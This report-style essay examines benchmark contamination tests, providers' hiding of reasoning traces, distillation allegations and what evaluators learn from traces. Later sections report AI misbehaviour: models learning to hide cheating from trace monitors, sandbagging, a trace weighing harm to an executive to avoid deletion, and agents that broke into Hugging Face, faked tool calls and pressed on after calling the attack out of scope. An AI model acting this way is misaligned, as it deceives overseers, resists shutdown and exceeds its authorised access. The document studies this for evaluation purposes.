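The evidence for the book result was weaker than it looked. Shi and colleagues validated Min-K% on books that ChatGPT was known to have memorized and on new books from 2023. Its AUROC, the probability that a random seen text scores higher than a random unseen one, was 0.88. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.91 on the same kind of data for a classifier that looked only at which words an extract contained and never queried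 a model. The classifier still reached 0.80 when no author appeared in both its training and test data. Much of Min-K%'s apparent success at detecting memorized books could therefore have come from differences between older and newer books.

Das and colleagues found the same flaw in all eight datasets they examined. WikiMIA, which Shi and colleagues built to compare such tests, contrasts Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 with pages about events from 2023 on. The best published test identified 43.2% of the seen pages while wrongly flagging 5% of the unseen ones. Checking whether a page mentioned any date from 2023 or later identified 52.3%, and the word classifier identified 94.7%. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports that most of the newer datasets it checked also have severe differences of this kind.

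A fair comparison needs seen and unseen texts from the same source and period. Duan and colleagues had this for Pythia, a family of open models, because its training collection, the Pile, has a held-out portion. They then replaced the unseen Wikipedia pages with pages from August 2023 or later. These are the AUROCs for the largest model, with 12 billion weights:

| Test | Unseen pages from the held-out portion | Newer unseen pages |
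|---|---|---|
| Loss (equivalent to perplexity) | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Reference model | 0.579 | 0.796 |
| Compressed length | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 |

With a fair comparison, all four tests performed close to chance. On six of the seven kinds of text, all except GitHub code, no test scored above 0.6 for any model size. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the size of the training data, most of which the model trains on only about once, and to the overlap between training texts and unseen ones. More than 30% of the seven-word sequences in a typical unseen Wikipedia page also appeared somewhere in the training data.

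The loss test also failed when Duan and colleagues replaced a single random token in texts the model had seen. It recognised none of them, even at a threshold that accepts 10% of unseen texts. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, had found that Min-K% did almost as well on paraphrased Wikipedia pages as on the originals. A test of exact wording should do worse on paraphrases, so Min-K% may mainly be detecting the period a page comes from.

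Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried a much stronger test in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained over 4,000 reference models, some with a given text and some without it, and checked which group the target model's loss on that text resembled. The AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70 for target models trained on their data once. For one small model, training twice on half as much data raised the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.74. No outsider could afford to run this test on a frontier model, and weaker tests are unlikely to do better on text that the model was trained on only once.

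Benchmark questions may be easier to detect than ordinary web pages, since popular ones appear on many sites. Shi and colleagues planted questions from four benchmarks in the training data of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and held back others from the same benchmarks, so the two groups did not differ in date. Min-K% reached an average AUROC of 0.86 and plain perplexity 0.84. But the result depended on how much each training step changed the model. With steps a tenth of the size, the AUROC of Min-K% fell from 0.91 to 0.64 on one benchmark.

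Evaluators also rarely need to know whether one particular question was in the training data. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference does work on language models, but only when it pools many documents. Suppose a test ranks a seen question above an unseen one only 55% of the time. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the averages of 500 seen and 500 unseen questions will differ by about 2.8 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence. Pooling also magnifies any difference in date or topic, so the comparison questions have to match the test questions closely on both.

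Closed APIs have therefore taken away little that worked for detecting single questions, but they do prevent evaluators from running the order test on whole benchmarks. That test needs no comparison questions and has a known false-alarm rate, and no test that uses only text offers both advantages.

### Contamination after reinforcement learning

Developers now train leading models extensively with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers rather than imitation of text. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether earlier contamination can still be detected after this training. They trained a small Qwen model on half the questions from six benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model, and then tried to distinguish these questions from the other half.

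The contamination raised the model's average benchmark score from 38.4% to 47.2%, and a test that used the loss to detect it had an AUROC of 0.75. After a short run of reinforcement learning on clean questions, the AUROC fell to 0.61. The model still scored 45.6%, against 40.5% for a model trained on clean data at both stages, so it kept more than half of the advantage it had gained from contamination. Wang and colleagues traced the fall in AUROC to clipping, a common technique that limits how far one update can change the model's behaviour. Without clipping, the AUROC fell by only about 0.02.

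They then trained finished reasoning models on test questions as a last step. One model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, yet almost every detection method stayed near chance. The models had also become more confident on similar questions they had not been trained on, so the methods could no longer tell the two groups apart.

Benchmark questions can also enter the training data during reinforcement learning. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulated this on four sets of maths and logic problems. On a Qwen model, perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.51 and Min-K% had 0.49. The paper's test, Self-Critique, has the model solve a problem, shows it that solution and asks for another. It then compares how the model's uncertainty rises and falls over the two replies. If the patterns are very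 similar, the model may be stuck on a line of reasoning that training rewarded. Self-Critique reached 0.70 on the Qwen model and 0.64 on another.

Self-Critique is an exception to the rule about access because it uses the probabilities of generated tokens. It worked almost as well with lists of only three tokens per position as with longer ones, so an evaluator could probably try it on GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off, but not on GPT-6 Astra. The evidence for the test is limited. Two of the four problem sets have only 15 seen and 15 unseen problems each, and on both sets the test's AUROC for the Qwen model was 0.72, with a standard error of about 0.09.

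### Tests that need only text

**Completing a question.** The most direct test gives the model the first part of a question and checks whether it writes the rest. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, cites a striking result by Wu and colleagues, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems in a benchmark called MATH-500 word for word from their first 60%. Anand measured how often the test goes wrong, using 60 recent problems from AIME, a US maths competition. These are the shares of problems that four models completed exactly:

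| Model | MATH-500, first 60% given | AIME, first 60% given | MATH-500, first 80% given | AIME, first 80% given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8.8% | 0% | 25.4% | 13.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.6% | 0% | 10.4% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 3.0% | 0% | 12.6% | 10.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 2.2% | 0% | 11.0% | 11.7% |

None of the seven models Anand tested completed an AIME problem exactly when given the first 60% of it. Given 80%, they completed 8.6% of the problems on average, because many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n". Olmo 3 completed slightly more AIME problems than MATH-500 problems when given 80%, so its 11% on MATH-500 is not evidence of contamination. Some of the models may have been trained on the 2025 AIME problems, but the rate was still 6.2% on the 2026 problems, which are newer than all seven models.

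The test also misses contamination. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed over half of the MATH-500 problems, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a further-trained version of it, completed only 2.6%. The further-trained model may still benefit from the leaked problems even though it can't recite them. Anand therefore treats a clean result as weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated. A clean result from a chat API is even weaker evidence. Anand gave the models raw text to continue, whereas a chat model has to follow an instruction to complete the question, and it will look uncontaminated if it refuses or answers the question instead.

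*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect contamination without requiring the model to recite anything. The model predicts a token of a document twice, first from the preceding text alone and then with extracts from three similar documents in the same dataset added before that text. The extracts usually improve predictions for a document the model did not see in training, but tend to interfere with its memory of one it did. In one example, they corrected ten predictions and spoiled one in an unseen patent, but corrected two and spoiled eleven in a seen one.

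The test checks 16 tokens in each of 100 documents, which takes 3,200 requests. Across 11 open base models, its average AUROC for separating seen from unseen datasets was 0.952, compared with 0.599 for Min-K%. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unseen datasets, it detected 89.3% of the seen ones. CoDeC, a similar test that uses log-probabilities, had a slightly higher AUROC of 0.961 but detected only 69.8% at the same false-positive rate. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) states that two tests with the same AUROC can differ in how well they detect a small amount of contamination.

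These are the best results for any test that uses only text, but the unseen datasets all date from after the models' training, the same weakness that undermined WikiMIA. Lau and colleagues reply that a difference in dates would hardly explain why helpful context makes predictions worse. That is reasonable, but context can spoil only predictions that were already right, so a very predictable dataset might also look as if the model had seen it. The test mostly kept its accuracy on models further trained to follow instructions, but Lau and colleagues did not report results for models with long reinforcement learning. They call their audits of closed models mainly exploratory and show where the results are unreliable.

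An evaluator can also show the model a passage among several paraphrases and ask which is the original. A model that does much better than guessing may remember the wording. This test suits a chat API because the answer is a single letter, but its published accuracy is hard to trust. Duarte and colleagues developed a test of this kind. Das and colleagues point out that one of its datasets was built by comparing older and newer papers, and they expected another, made from books, to share the flaws of the data behind the GPT-3 result. Lau and colleagues object that the multiple-choice format distorts the model's natural output and can hide what it remembers.

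A model that has memorized an answer should write nearly the same thing every time, so a test called CDD samples several replies and counts the edits needed to turn one into another. In two studies, it did little better than chance, which is an AUROC of 0.5. Tao and colleagues measured 0.51 on contamination during reinforcement learning, and Wang and colleagues measured between 0.50 and 0.56 on contaminated reasoning models. Reinforcement learning also makes replies more uniform on problems the model hasn't seen, so uniform replies are weak evidence of contamination.

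**Drops in score.** Evaluators can measure score inflation without determining whether a model remembers the test questions, by comparing its accuracy on the public benchmark with its accuracy on rewritten or new questions. Suppose a model falls from 85% to 74%, while comparable models fall from 80% to 77%. About 3 points of the model's drop probably come from the new questions being harder, and the other 8 may be inflation. ConStat is a statistical method for making this comparison. *CleanScore* (2026) reanalysed ConStat's data for models with known contamination and found an effect of +0.187 after training on the test questions and −0.012 after training only on the questions meant for training.

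This approach works on any API and measures what users of a benchmark care about, but a drop in score can have causes other than contamination. *CleanScore* notes that its own test cannot distinguish contamination from a mismatch between the two sets of questions. A model that learned the original questions may also do well on the rewritten ones, so the absence of a drop does not rule out contamination. *CleanScore* cites a comparison of twenty rewriting strategies, which found that none that preserved the questions' meaning resisted contamination significantly better than the original questions across all benchmarks.

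Newly written questions are safer, but only for a while. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that a new benchmark offers no protection once a system can access it, which may be the day it appears. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) proposes comparing published scores across benchmarks for signs that scores on one of them became inflated after its release, which requires no new questions. If the provider returns the reasoning trace, evaluators can also search it for signs that the model recalled an answer.

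A careful test can give convincing evidence that a model was trained on benchmark questions, for instance when the model finishes many long questions word for word. But a negative result can't rule out contamination, particularly from paraphrased questions. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) explains that a developer can introduce these by accident, by training on another model's output that closely resembles the benchmark or on online discussions that reword its questions.

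### What providers report about their own checks

Developers can search the training data for test questions, so they do not need to infer contamination from a model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues list the rules developers published between 2020 and 2023 for identifying contaminated test examples. GPT-3's developers counted a test example as contaminated if it shared any run of 13 words with the training data. Google's rule for PaLM required 70% of the example's eight-word runs to match. For Llama 2, Meta looked for matching runs of more than ten tokens.

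These rules can miss a reworded question. If someone changes every tenth word, no unbroken run is longer than nine words, so the GPT-3 rule does not flag the question. Only about a fifth of the eight-word runs survive, far below Google's 70% threshold. The rules can also flag questions the model may not have seen. Oren and colleagues give the example of SQuAD, a reading test with passages from Wikipedia. A model trained on Wikipedia has seen the passages but not necessarily the questions.

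Outsiders cannot repeat these searches for a closed model, because its training data is secret. They have to trust that the provider searched all of it, included the benchmarks that matter and made no mistakes. Oren and colleagues note that bugs have caused such filtering to fail, and that providers have often checked only selected benchmarks and have released some models without a contamination study. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that auditors always record their access to the model, their false positives and the time between the benchmark's release and the end of the training data. A provider could publish these details without releasing its training data.

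When training data is open, evaluators can search it directly for test questions. Anand searched the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, for a 15-word passage from the middle of each MATH-500 problem, and found it for 183 of the 346 problems that were long enough. For closed models, Shi and colleagues cite Marone and Van Durme's proposal that developers release a tool for checking whether a text was in the training data. Outsiders could then look for exact matches without seeing the data, but they would have to trust that the tool covered all of it.

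## How providers hide reasoning, and the reasons they give

A reasoning trace can show an evaluator that a model recalled a test question or planned something its answer leaves out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer give ordinary customers the full trace. Their published reasons are good grounds for withholding it from competitors, but much weaker grounds for withholding it from evaluators.

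### From full traces to empty fields

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, it hid the model's reasoning trace. ChatGPT users saw a summary, and API customers got only a count of reasoning tokens. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, and returned its full trace through the API. The next month Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and also showed the raw trace, except for passages that the company's safety systems encrypted.

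Anthropic called that display a research preview and said in *Claude's extended thinking* that visible reasoning might help people get around the model's safeguards. It also said that a model that learned in training that people would read its thoughts might start to think differently or hide some of them. In May 2025, Anthropic switched to summaries with Claude 4, and Google did the same with Gemini 2.5.

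Anthropic has since changed the default again. On Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, the API leaves the reasoning field empty unless the customer asks for a summary, and Anthropic says that no display setting returns the raw trace. OpenAI also sends summaries only on request, and customers may have to verify their organisation's identity to get them from the latest models.

| Model | Release | What the API returns of the trace |
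|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | A token count |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | The full text |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | The full text, except encrypted passages |
| Claude 4 | May 2025 | A summary |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | A summary, on request |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and later Claude models | From 2026 | No text by default; a summary, on request |

### What happens to a hidden trace

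A model generates a hidden trace the same way it generates a visible one, and the tokens still count toward the customer's limit on output length. OpenAI warns that a model can reach this limit while it is still reasoning, in which case the customer pays for the tokens and gets no answer. The API marks such a response as incomplete, but an evaluator who overlooks the mark will score it as a wrong answer when the model only ran out of tokens. OpenAI suggests leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at first.

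A second model summarizes Claude's reasoning while Claude is still producing it, so customers can read the summary as it arrives. The reasoning model does not receive the summary. On Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines of the summary are more detailed than the rest, and Anthropic recommends these lines to customers who are refining their prompts. Several newer Claude models also write short progress notes between tool calls for the person watching. Customers get only summaries of these notes too, although they pay for the full notes.

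A reasoning summary can be longer than the answer it accompanies. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks for the capital of France. The summary is more than 70 words long and describes the model considering whether to mention Parisian history, art and culture. The answer is six words long and mentions none of these. A customer cannot tell whether the model considered them or the summarizer padded out a very short trace.

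Claude's API returns reasoning in a block whose signature field holds the full trace in encrypted form, whether or not the block also includes readable text. If the block's text field is empty, the server ignores anything the customer adds there before sending the block back. An evaluator therefore cannot change a step in the reasoning and have the model continue from there to see whether the answer changes.

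On seven recent Anthropic models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, the API now checks that the conversation before each of these blocks is unchanged. It can reject the request if the customer has edited an earlier message, the system instructions or the list of tools. This interferes with a common experiment, in which an evaluator changes one detail of a conversation and reruns the rest to find out what influenced the model.

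Reasoning blocks from four models, including Fable 5.2, also work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. The API drops blocks from any other account, with no error or other notice in the response. If an evaluator sends a saved conversation to a colleague at another institution, the colleague's rerun will lack the earlier reasoning.

OpenAI uses encrypted blocks less often. It normally stores the trace on its own servers, and the customer refers to it by the earlier response's ID. The encrypted copy is for customers who have told OpenAI not to keep their data.

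### Refusals and suspensions

Customers who cannot get the trace may ask the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer. On six Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic may refuse this request and label the refusal "reasoning_extraction". Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, warns in its documentation that attempts to extract raw reasoning by any means other than the summary setting may lead to suspension or throttling (a cap on how many requests the customer can send).

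These rules can affect evaluators who have no interest in copying a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) includes an example prompt that asks for expert data analysis backed by "complete and transparent reasoning". The company says the prompt may look harmless alone but becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, with repetitive wording and a narrow range of subjects.

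A benchmark run looks much the same, apart from the number of accounts. The evaluator sends thousands of prompts built from one template, and may send each one 50 times to measure calibration by repeated sampling.

A labelled refusal does little damage to an evaluation, because the evaluator can count it separately from wrong answers. Altered output would be harder to notice. Anthropic is developing safeguards that make Claude's outputs less useful for training other models, and intends them not to affect legitimate customers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) mentions real-time defences that can degrade the performance of a model trained on Gemini's outputs. Neither company reports having mistaken an evaluator for someone trying to copy its model, but if one did, the evaluator might unknowingly publish scores for a deliberately weakened service.

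### Distillation and the allegations about it

OpenAI originally said it hid o1's reasoning for user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace for misbehaviour. It gave these reasons in *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, the post that introduced the model. Kevin Weil, then the company's chief product officer, stated the commercial concern more plainly in January 2025, when he told Reddit users that showing the whole trace leads to competitive distillation.

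OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, calls the model's reasoning trace "protected reasoning". It argues that extracting this trace can reveal information withheld from the answer and help others reproduce the model's capabilities. Anthropic says only that summarizing the reasoning prevents misuse.

All three companies have accused others of distilling their models without permission. OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released R1, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). It then wrote to the US House of Representatives' committee on China. Mahmood, who testified to the same committee in April 2026, dates that letter to 12 February. In it, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories and of disguising its methods. Google and Anthropic published their own accusations the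 same month, and OpenAI made another in September:

| Accuser | Accused | Scale | What the accused were after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe rewording of political questions |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
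| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | Coding and tool use |
| Google, February 2026 | Not named | Over 100,000 prompts | Reasoning in languages other than English |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | People working for Moonshot AI, for part of the activity | 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users at the peak | Reasoning traces |

Anthropic, which does not sell access to Claude in China, alleges that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, many of them through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy Claude with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. Google Threat Intelligence Group blamed private companies and researchers around the world rather than one country, and reported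 that Google's systems caught the campaign in real time.

The US government also accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale, in an April 2026 White House memo quoted by ASIS International. In July, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, claimed to have information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop its new open-weight model, Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more cautious at the time, saying it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*).

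OpenAI made its accusation against Moonshot on 30 September. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI noticed low-level activity on 1 July, and the activity peaked on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI had identified 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it shut the operation down. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on 16 July, before the peak, so most of this activity cannot explain how good that model was. OpenAI worded its claim carefully, calling the activity "consistent with" distillation. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported that OpenAI had accused Moonshot of distilling OpenAI's models to improve its own.

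Providers differ in how much evidence they give for naming particular companies. Anthropic described its evidence, including network addresses, payment methods and account details that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but did not publish the records. OpenAI gave no evidence for blaming Moonshot and told Johnson that it was withholding further information for security reasons. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment and reported no reply.

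DeepSeek has partly answered the accusation about R1. In its paper on the model, it acknowledges that some web pages in the training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but denies intentionally including such answers. Mahmood cited the same paper to the House committee as a description of how DeepSeek used external data to improve R1.

China's Commerce Ministry gave the fullest reply, in a statement about the Kimi K3 accusation. In the statement, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, the ministry calls the American claims baseless and says many US companies have distilled Chinese models. It also argues that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for copying to explain them. That argument is weak if Anthropic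 is right that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

### How much a hidden trace protects

Researchers have good evidence that reasoning traces are valuable training material. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained an open model with 32 billion weights on only 1,000 questions, with answers and reasoning traces from a Gemini model whose API still returned the traces. Its score on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50%. DeepSeek trained a model of the same size on about 800,000 outputs from its R1 model, and it scored 72.6% on that test. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the same kind of base model, it scored 47%.

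Neither experiment separates the value of the trace from that of the answer. Li, Cao and colleagues came closer in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) by altering the traces before training on them. Using traces that ended in wrong answers instead of correct ones lowered accuracy by only 3.2%. Deleting steps or shuffling their order did much more harm. The student model apparently learned more from how the steps followed one another than from the results. A summary leaves out steps, so training on summaries probably works much less well than training on full traces, although Li and colleagues did not test this.

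Hiding the trace also makes the visible text more expensive for competitors to train on. In OpenAI's example response, only 162 of the 1,186 billed tokens were visible, so a competitor would pay more than seven times as much per token of training text as it would if all the tokens were visible.

But much of the alleged copying did not depend on traces. By Anthropic's figures, MiniMax accounted for nearly four fifths of the exchanges, and it targeted coding and tool use. The model's code and tool calls are valuable in themselves, and a provider cannot hide them from paying customers. DeepSeek allegedly also had Claude grade other models' answers, and a copier needs only the grades for that. Anthropic's models were already returning summaries instead of traces by then, so the policy did not prevent any of this.

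The allegations also suggest that competitors look for substitutes for hidden reasoning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to them, and Moonshot tried in a later phase to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Reasoning written after the fact may differ from the original, but a student model can still learn from it. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that competitors can also buy records of conversations from third parties, which companies find hard to block.

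Withholding the trace therefore makes a model's reasoning harder to copy, but does little to protect its other skills. The *s1* result does give providers a reason to choose evaluators carefully and bind them by contract, because if 1,000 traces can improve a model that much, a provider could lose something of value through one careless recipient. It doesn't justify refusing every evaluator, and a test of a few hundred questions needs far fewer traces than a competitor would want.

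Secrecy may also help providers legally, though they do not list this among their reasons. Trade secret law protects only information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. LawAI, a research institute, argues that this makes it hard to claim a model's ordinary outputs as trade secrets, since anyone with an account can get them. It adds that the case would be different for non-public reasoning chains or for token probabilities. Returning either to every customer would weaken a provider's position in court, which gives it a motive to withhold both.

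### Speed, unsafe content and monitoring

Anthropic says the main benefit of returning no reasoning text is that the answer starts to appear sooner, because the server does not have to send the reasoning first. This is a sensible reason for the default, since many customers never show the reasoning to anyone. But it does not explain why customers who are willing to wait cannot ask for the raw reasoning, which Anthropic would not have to summarize.

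Traces can also contain material that the model would not put in an answer. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon might work through part of the chemistry before it decides to refuse. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues recovered hidden traces from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, and found hazardous information in some traces where the visible answer was a safe refusal (*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, 2026).

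Providers can withhold unsafe content without hiding the whole reasoning trace. Anthropic's API can encrypt only the passages that its safety systems flag, as it did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and leave the rest readable. Such a filter will miss some dangerous passages, so the risk is still a fair reason not to show traces to everyone. It is a weaker reason to withhold them from evaluators who test models for dangerous knowledge, because they need to see that material.

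In 2024, OpenAI gave monitoring as one reason for hiding the reasoning trace. It wanted to check the trace for signs that a model was manipulating its user. This works only if the model reasons freely, so the company decided not to train the trace to follow its policies or please readers. A trace without that training may contain things a company would not want its customers to see, so OpenAI hid it.

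The first half of this argument has experimental support. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for traces that revealed its cheating on programming tasks, it learned to cheat without mentioning the cheating in its traces. Training traces to look good can therefore make them useless to the company for detecting misbehaviour.

The second half of the argument does not follow as easily. Training on the trace spoils it, but reading it does not change the model's weights. Showing traces to millions of customers does carry an indirect risk, because complaints about strange or offensive reasoning could tempt a company to train that reasoning away. Hiding the trace from the public removes that temptation. A few dozen evaluators looking for dangerous behaviour would not create the same pressure, and they would have good reason to object if the company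 started cleaning up the traces.

In August 2025, OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and whose full reasoning anyone can read. It said it had not trained their reasoning traces directly, so that people could monitor them for misbehaviour, and it advised developers not to show the raw traces to their users. The need to avoid training the traces therefore cannot explain why OpenAI hides the reasoning of its strongest models, though commercial reasons can.

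One version of the monitoring concern does apply to evaluators. If they publish traces with notes on what exposed a model, a later model trained on that text may learn which kinds of reasoning attract attention. A provider can guard against this with an access agreement that requires evaluators to keep the traces private.

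## What evaluators can learn from a reasoning trace and from its summary

A score shows how often a model succeeds, but evaluators often want to know why it succeeded or failed. A model may score zero on a programming task because it lacks the skill or because a mistake in the setup made the task impossible. The full reasoning trace often helps evaluators tell which. A summary helps less, and evaluators can't use summaries to count how often a model does something unless they know how much the summaries leave out.

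### What the answer leaves open

Evaluators read traces mainly to answer five questions:

| Question | What the answer alone cannot show | What the trace may contain |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the model fail? | Whether the model, the instructions or the task was at fault | The step that went wrong, or a remark that the task is impossible |
| Did it exploit the scoring? | Whether a program that passes the tests also solves the problem | A plan to pass the tests without solving the problem |
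| Did it recall the answer? | Whether the model knew the result before it wrote out the derivation | The answer, stated before any working |
| Did it take the task for a test? | Whether the model would behave as well outside a test | A remark that the scenario looks artificial |
| Did it hold back? | Whether an error was deliberate | A decision to do worse than it could |

Evaluators call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. A model might do it if it expected a high score on a dangerous skill to lead to restrictions.

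The answers can change a published result. METR, a non-profit that tests leading models for dangerous abilities, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In November 2025, it estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, at 2 hours 42 minutes. METR then examined failed runs and found seven faulty tasks. Excluding them raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR had also marked 14 of 385 runs as failures because the model had cheated. Counting those as successes would have raised the original estimate to about 3 hours 48 minutes.

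These corrections may not have required any traces. METR used an AI monitor to find the cheating and confirmed each case by hand, but it did not say whether the monitor could read the model's reasoning in those runs. Cheating on a programming task often leaves evidence in the code, but evaluators depend more on the trace to find sandbagging, which usually leaves no such evidence.

### What raw traces added

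Before GPT-5's release in August 2025, METR had an AI review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

METR examined 81 transcripts of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with raw traces. People read the 30 that came from fictional scenarios designed to tempt a model into doing harm. A monitor based on GPT-5 searched the other 51 for sandbagging and flagged seven, all false alarms. METR treated the result as limited support for its view that the model was no more capable than its scores suggested. In an earlier test, the monitor had caught only 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. Even if the 81 runs were a random sample of the model's work, finding no cases would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

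The traces also differed between runs that ended the same way. In one scenario, an executive who is about to delete the model is trapped in a life-threatening situation, and the model can cancel the emergency services. It didn't cancel them in any of ten runs, but in one trace it noted that the deletion might stop if the executive were incapacitated, then reasoned that it could not let him come to harm.

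Raw traces mattered most in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on the hacking benchmark ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged on an unauthorised message board.

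The agents downloaded private datasets, and METR concluded that most of them wanted to find out how the scoring worked rather than get the answers to their tasks. It had AI models sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour by main motive. The models classified about 60% as mainly trying to learn about the scorer and about 30% as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR did not have time to check this sorting in detail, and it warned that the two motives were often hard to separate.

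The traces and messages also show why the agents resorted to an attack. They had already worked out how to compute the "flags", the secret strings that prove a successful hack, but held off submitting them because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have received full marks without attacking anyone.

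Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, so it is hard to explain their behaviour as a misunderstanding. One noted this and then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The record of actions alone would have shown that no agent alerted a human, but it took a search of all the transcripts to find that only three to six had considered it.

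Sometimes the reasoning was a better record than the log of actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, in which the log showed one command while the computer ran another. In one test, the logged command should have printed "REAL", but the logged output was "SPOOFTEST", and the agent's reasoning confirms that the fake worked. All the fakes METR found were small and obvious, though it could not rule out subtler ones. The agents showed little sign of trying to disguise their reasoning. METR suspects this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on traces.

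Remarks about being tested are harder to interpret. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* withdraws an earlier claim that a correlation between such remarks and honest behavior was clear evidence that GPT-5 behaved honestly because it suspected an evaluation. Crudely written scenarios could also produce this correlation, because they might look artificial and give a model little reason to deceive anyone. The model would then mention tests more often in the scenarios where it behaves well, even if its suspicion had no effect. To find out whether suspicion affects behavior, an evaluator has to remove the signs of a test and run the scenario again.

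### What a summary loses

Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of Claude's reasoning, but its documentation gives no figure for how much they leave out. The ideas that matter to a customer checking a calculation may also differ from the ones an evaluator needs.

Panfilov and colleagues made a rare direct comparison of commercial models' reasoning traces with their summaries. On programming problems, Claude's summaries were about a fifth as long as the reasoning. The researchers also compared 18 traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol with their summaries, using problems from the 2025 AIME maths competition.

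In nine of the 18 Opus traces, the model stated the answer before deriving it, which suggests that it remembered the problem. Eight of the nine summaries preserved this evidence. The ninth also began with the answer, but it replaced "Let me verify by computing" with "Let me set up coordinates". A reader could therefore think the answer came from the calculation that follows, when the model was only checking an answer it already had.

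Another summary omitted a sign of doubt. The model had tried to remember the area of a region, written down a value with a question mark, and then calculated a different one. The summary reported the half-remembered value as fact, two sentences before the calculated one. The worst case came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which counted 1,920 favourable arrangements out of 10,395 and reduced the fraction to 128/693 in its trace. The summary covered only the last part of the trace, about how to present the answer, and contained no mathematics.

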